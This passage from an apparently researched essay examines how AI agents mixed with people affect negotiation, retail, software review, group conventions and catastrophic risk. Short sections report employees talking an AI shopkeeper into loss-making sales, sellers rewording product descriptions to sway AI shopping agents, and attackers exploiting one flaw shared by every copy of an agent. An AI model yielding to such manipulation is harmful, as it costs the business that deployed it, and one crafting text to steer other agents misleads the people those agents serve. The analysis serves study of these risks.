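| Participants learned that the opponent was or might be a person | +6.7 points |
| Participants learned that it was or might be "an AI" | No detectable effect |
| Participants learned that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 points |
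| The opponent really was an AI | −9.3 points |

Despite the lower prices, both players finished with a profit in only 5.1% of pairs that included an AI, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. Two people sometimes took turns winning at low prices. The AIs had learned from 206 human pairs, but both players had succeeded in only 28 of them, so the AIs had few examples of mutual success. An agent that reproduces typical human behaviour may therefore miss the uncommon habits that benefit both sides.

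### A possible benefit for people without an AI

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) looked for spillovers by having 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. In one of the three games, players could let an AI make offers for them. Players who never used this option still earned 21.6% more than people in an earlier experiment without AI, perhaps because the AI made better offers to everyone.

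But this result was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the players who refused the AI may simply have been better bargainers. In another game, where the AI only gave advice, its offers were about as good and about as many succeeded, yet players who ignored it did no better than people in the earlier experiment. If good offers alone had caused the benefit, it should have appeared in both games.

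The benefit would also depend on people using the AI. Only 19% said they would choose to let it act for them in future, while 44% preferred advice they could change. Other players could not tell who was using AI, so the experiment left out any penalty for being seen to use it.

### AI shopkeepers and shoppers

Customers have an obvious reason to test an AI shopkeeper's limits. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company's own employees talked an AI shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, puts losses from AI-run vending machines in offices and newsrooms at more than $1,000.

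The AI shopkeeper was also at fault, since its job was to make money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models made the shop profitable by December 2025, although people continued to manipulate it. A better agent reduced the damage, but customers still risked nothing by trying to manipulate it.

Sellers can exploit AI shoppers too. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested product descriptions that an AI had rewritten to suit AI buyers. Most changes made almost no difference, but in 25% of cases one revision significantly raised the product's market share, as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports. A driver who bullies a robotaxi gains a few seconds and has to do it again at the next junction, but a seller who finds wording that works on one shopping agent can use it on every customer with the same agent.

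When agents bargain with each other, the stronger one may get the better deal. Buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in simulated retail negotiations, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. Giving everyone an agent would not remove this extra cost if some people could afford only the weaker ones.

### Shared software work

Software projects provide the best example outside traffic of agents that do acceptable work but burden the people around them. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which somebody usually reviews before merging it. AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on the code-sharing site GitHub in June 2026, according to Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*

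*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often. The comparison covers only changes that projects had accepted, so it may make agents look better than they would without reviewers.

The total number of new bugs can rise even if each change is safer, and robotaxis that add miles to the road create the same problem. A project that merges twice as many changes, each a third less likely to contain a bug, ends up with a third more new bugs, although the extra code may also bring extra benefits.

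Reviewers' time is a second limit. Suppose a team can review 100 changes a week. In a standard queueing model, where changes arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the average wait for a decision is

weeks to a decision = 1 ÷ (100 − changes arriving each week)

With 80 changes a week, the wait is a twentieth of a week, or about eight hours. With 96 changes, it is a quarter of a week, or 42 hours. A 20% rise in the number of changes therefore makes everyone wait five times as long, including people who never use an agent. This can happen even if every encounter between a reviewer and an agent goes well, so the crash formula would not account for it.

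Real delays have grown by a similar factor. Treude and Baltes cite data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking developers' work. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, or more than fivefold, between organisations' periods of lowest and highest AI use, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Other changes over the same period may have contributed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

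Some projects have protected their reviewers by restricting who can contribute. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for, and the web browser project Ladybird accepts changes only from its own maintainers. These rules exclude newcomers who write every line by hand as well as those who submit an agent's work. Treude and Baltes warn that such rules may also reduce what people learn from code review.

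These effects are harder to count than crashes. If a developer reviews a change while talking to an agent, the pull request may contain no record of that review, so Faros AI's figure for unreviewed changes could be too high. Projects that stop accepting pull requests disappear from the data.

The change has also been much faster than on the roads. The five coding agents that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied came out between November 2024 and May 2025, little more than a year before agents reached 17 million pull requests a month. Automatic emergency braking will probably take nearly four decades to reach 95% of American vehicles.

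### Groups without settled rules

Drivers and robotaxis start with the same traffic laws, but the people and AI agents in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had to develop a shared convention from nothing. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape and then saw how closely their descriptions matched.

When agents made up 12.5% of the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups. They were 23% less alike when agents made up a third of the group, and about 15% less alike when agents made up half. Agreement recovered when agents made up 75%, but the descriptions then followed the agents' style of listing triangles and squares, where people had tended to see something like a sitting rabbit.

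Anyone relying on an early trial with a few agents would have predicted steady improvement and missed the drop at middle shares. But the size of that drop depended on the model. When a weaker model made up a third of the group, agreement was about as high as at a 75% share. Some traffic simulations also had the most conflicts at middle shares, but their vehicles agreed on which side of the road to use.

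### When one failure is enough

The traffic results are least useful for harms so large that one failure is enough, such as the release of a deadly engineered virus. Suppose that 1,000 independent actors each have a 0.1% chance of causing such a catastrophe in a year. If *N* of them remain after safe agents have replaced the rest, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − 0.999^*N*

With all 1,000 remaining, the chance is 63%. Replacing half with perfectly safe agents lowers it only to 39%.

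| Actors replaced | Expected failures in a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% | 99.3% |
| 900 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 990 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Replacing half the actors with automated agents halves the expected number of failures, just as it would halve single-vehicle crashes. The expected number is the right measure in traffic, because preventing the second crash of the year is worth as much as preventing the first. It is the wrong measure if the first failure is a catastrophe from which nobody recovers, because preventing a second failure would then be worth nothing.

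The length of the mixed period also matters more here. With half the actors replaced, a catastrophe within ten years is still almost certain. Even with 90% replaced, the risk over ten years is the same as over one year with none replaced.

Who adopts the safe agents can matter more than how many people do. If 50 of the 1,000 actors account for 90% of the total risk, replacing only those 50 lowers the annual chance to about 10%, whereas replacing the other 950 leaves it at 60%. Reckless or malicious actors may well be the last to accept an agent that refuses to cause harm.

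### Agents that stop other people's failures

These figures assume that a safe agent prevents only the failures of the person it replaces. If the agents can also detect and block a share *d* of everyone else's failures, the chance becomes

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − 0.001 × (1 − *d*))^*N*

When agents replace half the actors, the annual chance falls from 39% to 22% if they also block 50% of the remaining failures, and to 5% if they block 90%. If agents replace a tenth of the actors but block 90% of the others' failures, the chance is about 9%, compared with 39% when they replace half and block none. A few agents that block other actors' failures can therefore lower the risk for everyone, much as one well-driven car smoothed the traffic behind it.

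Waymo's cars block other people's failures only in a narrow sense. They can avoid a driver who runs a red light into their path, but they can't stop that driver from hitting someone else. To block such failures, an agent needs access to what other people are doing and the power to interfere.

An agent that blocks other actors' failures will also block some legitimate steps by mistake. Suppose the 500 remaining actors each take 1,000 legitimate steps a year that look risky. If the agent wrongly stops 1% of them, it will block 5,000 a year, while the actors average one real failure every two years. People may switch off such a system or find ways around it. Others may trust it too much, like pedestrians who stop looking for cars in marked crosswalks. If the remaining actors became twice as likely to fail, a system that blocked 90% of failures would leave about a 10% annual chance of one getting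 through, instead of 5%.

### One flaw in every copy

Having several agents watch for the same failure helps much less if they are copies of one another. Suppose each of five agents catches 40% of failures. If their misses are independent, together they catch 92%, and with half the actors replaced the annual chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. If all five miss the same failures, they still catch only 40%, and the annual chance is 26%.

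Shared flaws can sometimes reduce risk. Suppose 1,000 imperfect agents each have a 0.01% chance of failing in a year. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%. If they fail only through one flaw they all share, the chance is 0.01%, but then all 1,000 fail together. Sharing the flaw therefore lowers the risk where one failure is enough for catastrophe, but it is much more dangerous where the harm depends on many failures at once, as in a market collapse.

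This calculation also assumes that chance alone triggers the flaw. But an attacker who finds it in one copy can use it against the others before anyone fixes it.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents resemble one another more than people do. In *LLM Trading* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues ran experimental markets in which every trader was a language model. The models varied less in strategy than people and mostly kept prices near the true value. But in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), markets of language models produced bubbles and crashes, so similar agents do not always trade sensibly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, before anyone had interacted, the agents' descriptions were much closer to one another than people's were. When agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61% of the words in its final vocabulary.

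Copies are also easier to correct, because one software update can repair them all within days. An update can also spread a new fault just as fast, so companies have a reason to try it on a small share of copies first. Such a trial should catch common faults, but it could easily miss one that needs a rare trigger or a determined attacker.

People's expectations can change more slowly than an agent's behaviour. American drivers took about three years to get used to a third brake light, even though the light stayed the same throughout. When an agent's behaviour changes overnight, the people who deal with it may keep acting for months on what they learned from the previous version.
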